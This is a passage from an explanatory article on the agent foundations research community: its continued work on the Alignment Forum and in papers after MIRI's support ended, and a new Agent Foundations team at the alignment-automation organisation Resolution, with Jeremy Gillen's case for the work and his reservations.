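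The Alignment Forum became one of the places where they looked for it. In 2024 the forum's page for agent foundations listed a post titled *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* and an offer of an independent fellowship. It also listed new research questions, including *Open Problems in AIXI Agent Foundations* by Cole Wyeth, who the next year co-wrote the paper that completed the work on the grain of truth problem. At least seven posts received the agent foundations tag over about two months, so people were still writing about the subject after MIRI's support ended.

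The Alignment Forum had changed less. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, runs it. The forum's builders, quoted on the EA Forum, wrote that two decades earlier they might have put the same effort into a conference or a journal. They chose a forum because they thought it could provide faster and more thorough peer review, and so help the field develop good standards. It is unclear how many members the forum has in 2026, or whether its moderators still decide on outside submissions within three days, as they promised in 2021.

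Researchers also published the recent work on reflective oracles, on trust between an agent and its later selves, and on corrigibility as papers, which people can cite without depending on any forum's software.

### A new team at Resolution

In 2026 several of the theorists were working for the same organisation again. They had joined Resolution, a new organisation that aims to use AI to automate alignment research. According to *Open Thread 445*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, Resolution raised $160 million in its first couple of months and had nearly 30 staff. It had also merged with Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks develop during training.

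In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen announced that the team's first members are himself, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant were among IAFF's main authors. The team plans to recruit more experienced researchers soon, and interns and junior researchers later.

Gillen's case for the work resembles the one MIRI made in 2014. In most fields of engineering, people can reason precisely about situations they have never observed and design accordingly. Gillen argues that the field of AI lacks this ability, and that new theory could help people ask more exact questions about how a superintelligent system would behave after it had learned a great deal, modified itself and dealt with other agents. He also wants the team to be motivated by curiosity, because he thinks researchers without it too easily avoid the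 deepest confusions.

The current projects concern the nature of concepts, better foundations for game theory, and trust and legitimacy. The work on trust and legitimacy continues that of *Understanding Trust*, which examines when an agent will leave its own decision procedure unchanged. Gillen names nine lines of research that the team hopes to build on. They include updateless decision theory, reflective oracles, logical induction and corrigibility, all of which IAFF's members worked on. For background, he refers readers to *Embedded Agency* and the papers behind MIRI's technical agenda rather than the old posts.

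Gillen, a member of the team, thinks the work, like most AI safety research, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. He generally gives higher priority to efforts to delay or stop the race towards it, but still sees value in adding to the knowledge that alignment will need. His priorities are close to the view that led MIRI to drop the subject.

The team joined Resolution partly to find out whether AI could speed up the theory, though Gillen is not sure how much it will help. He also worried that research on automation might make AI systems more capable in general and so shorten the time available. His best guess is that Resolution will only make good use of abilities AI already has. But he writes that joining is not a moral or technical endorsement of everything else the organisation does. Resolution plans to publish some of its future discussions of the question.
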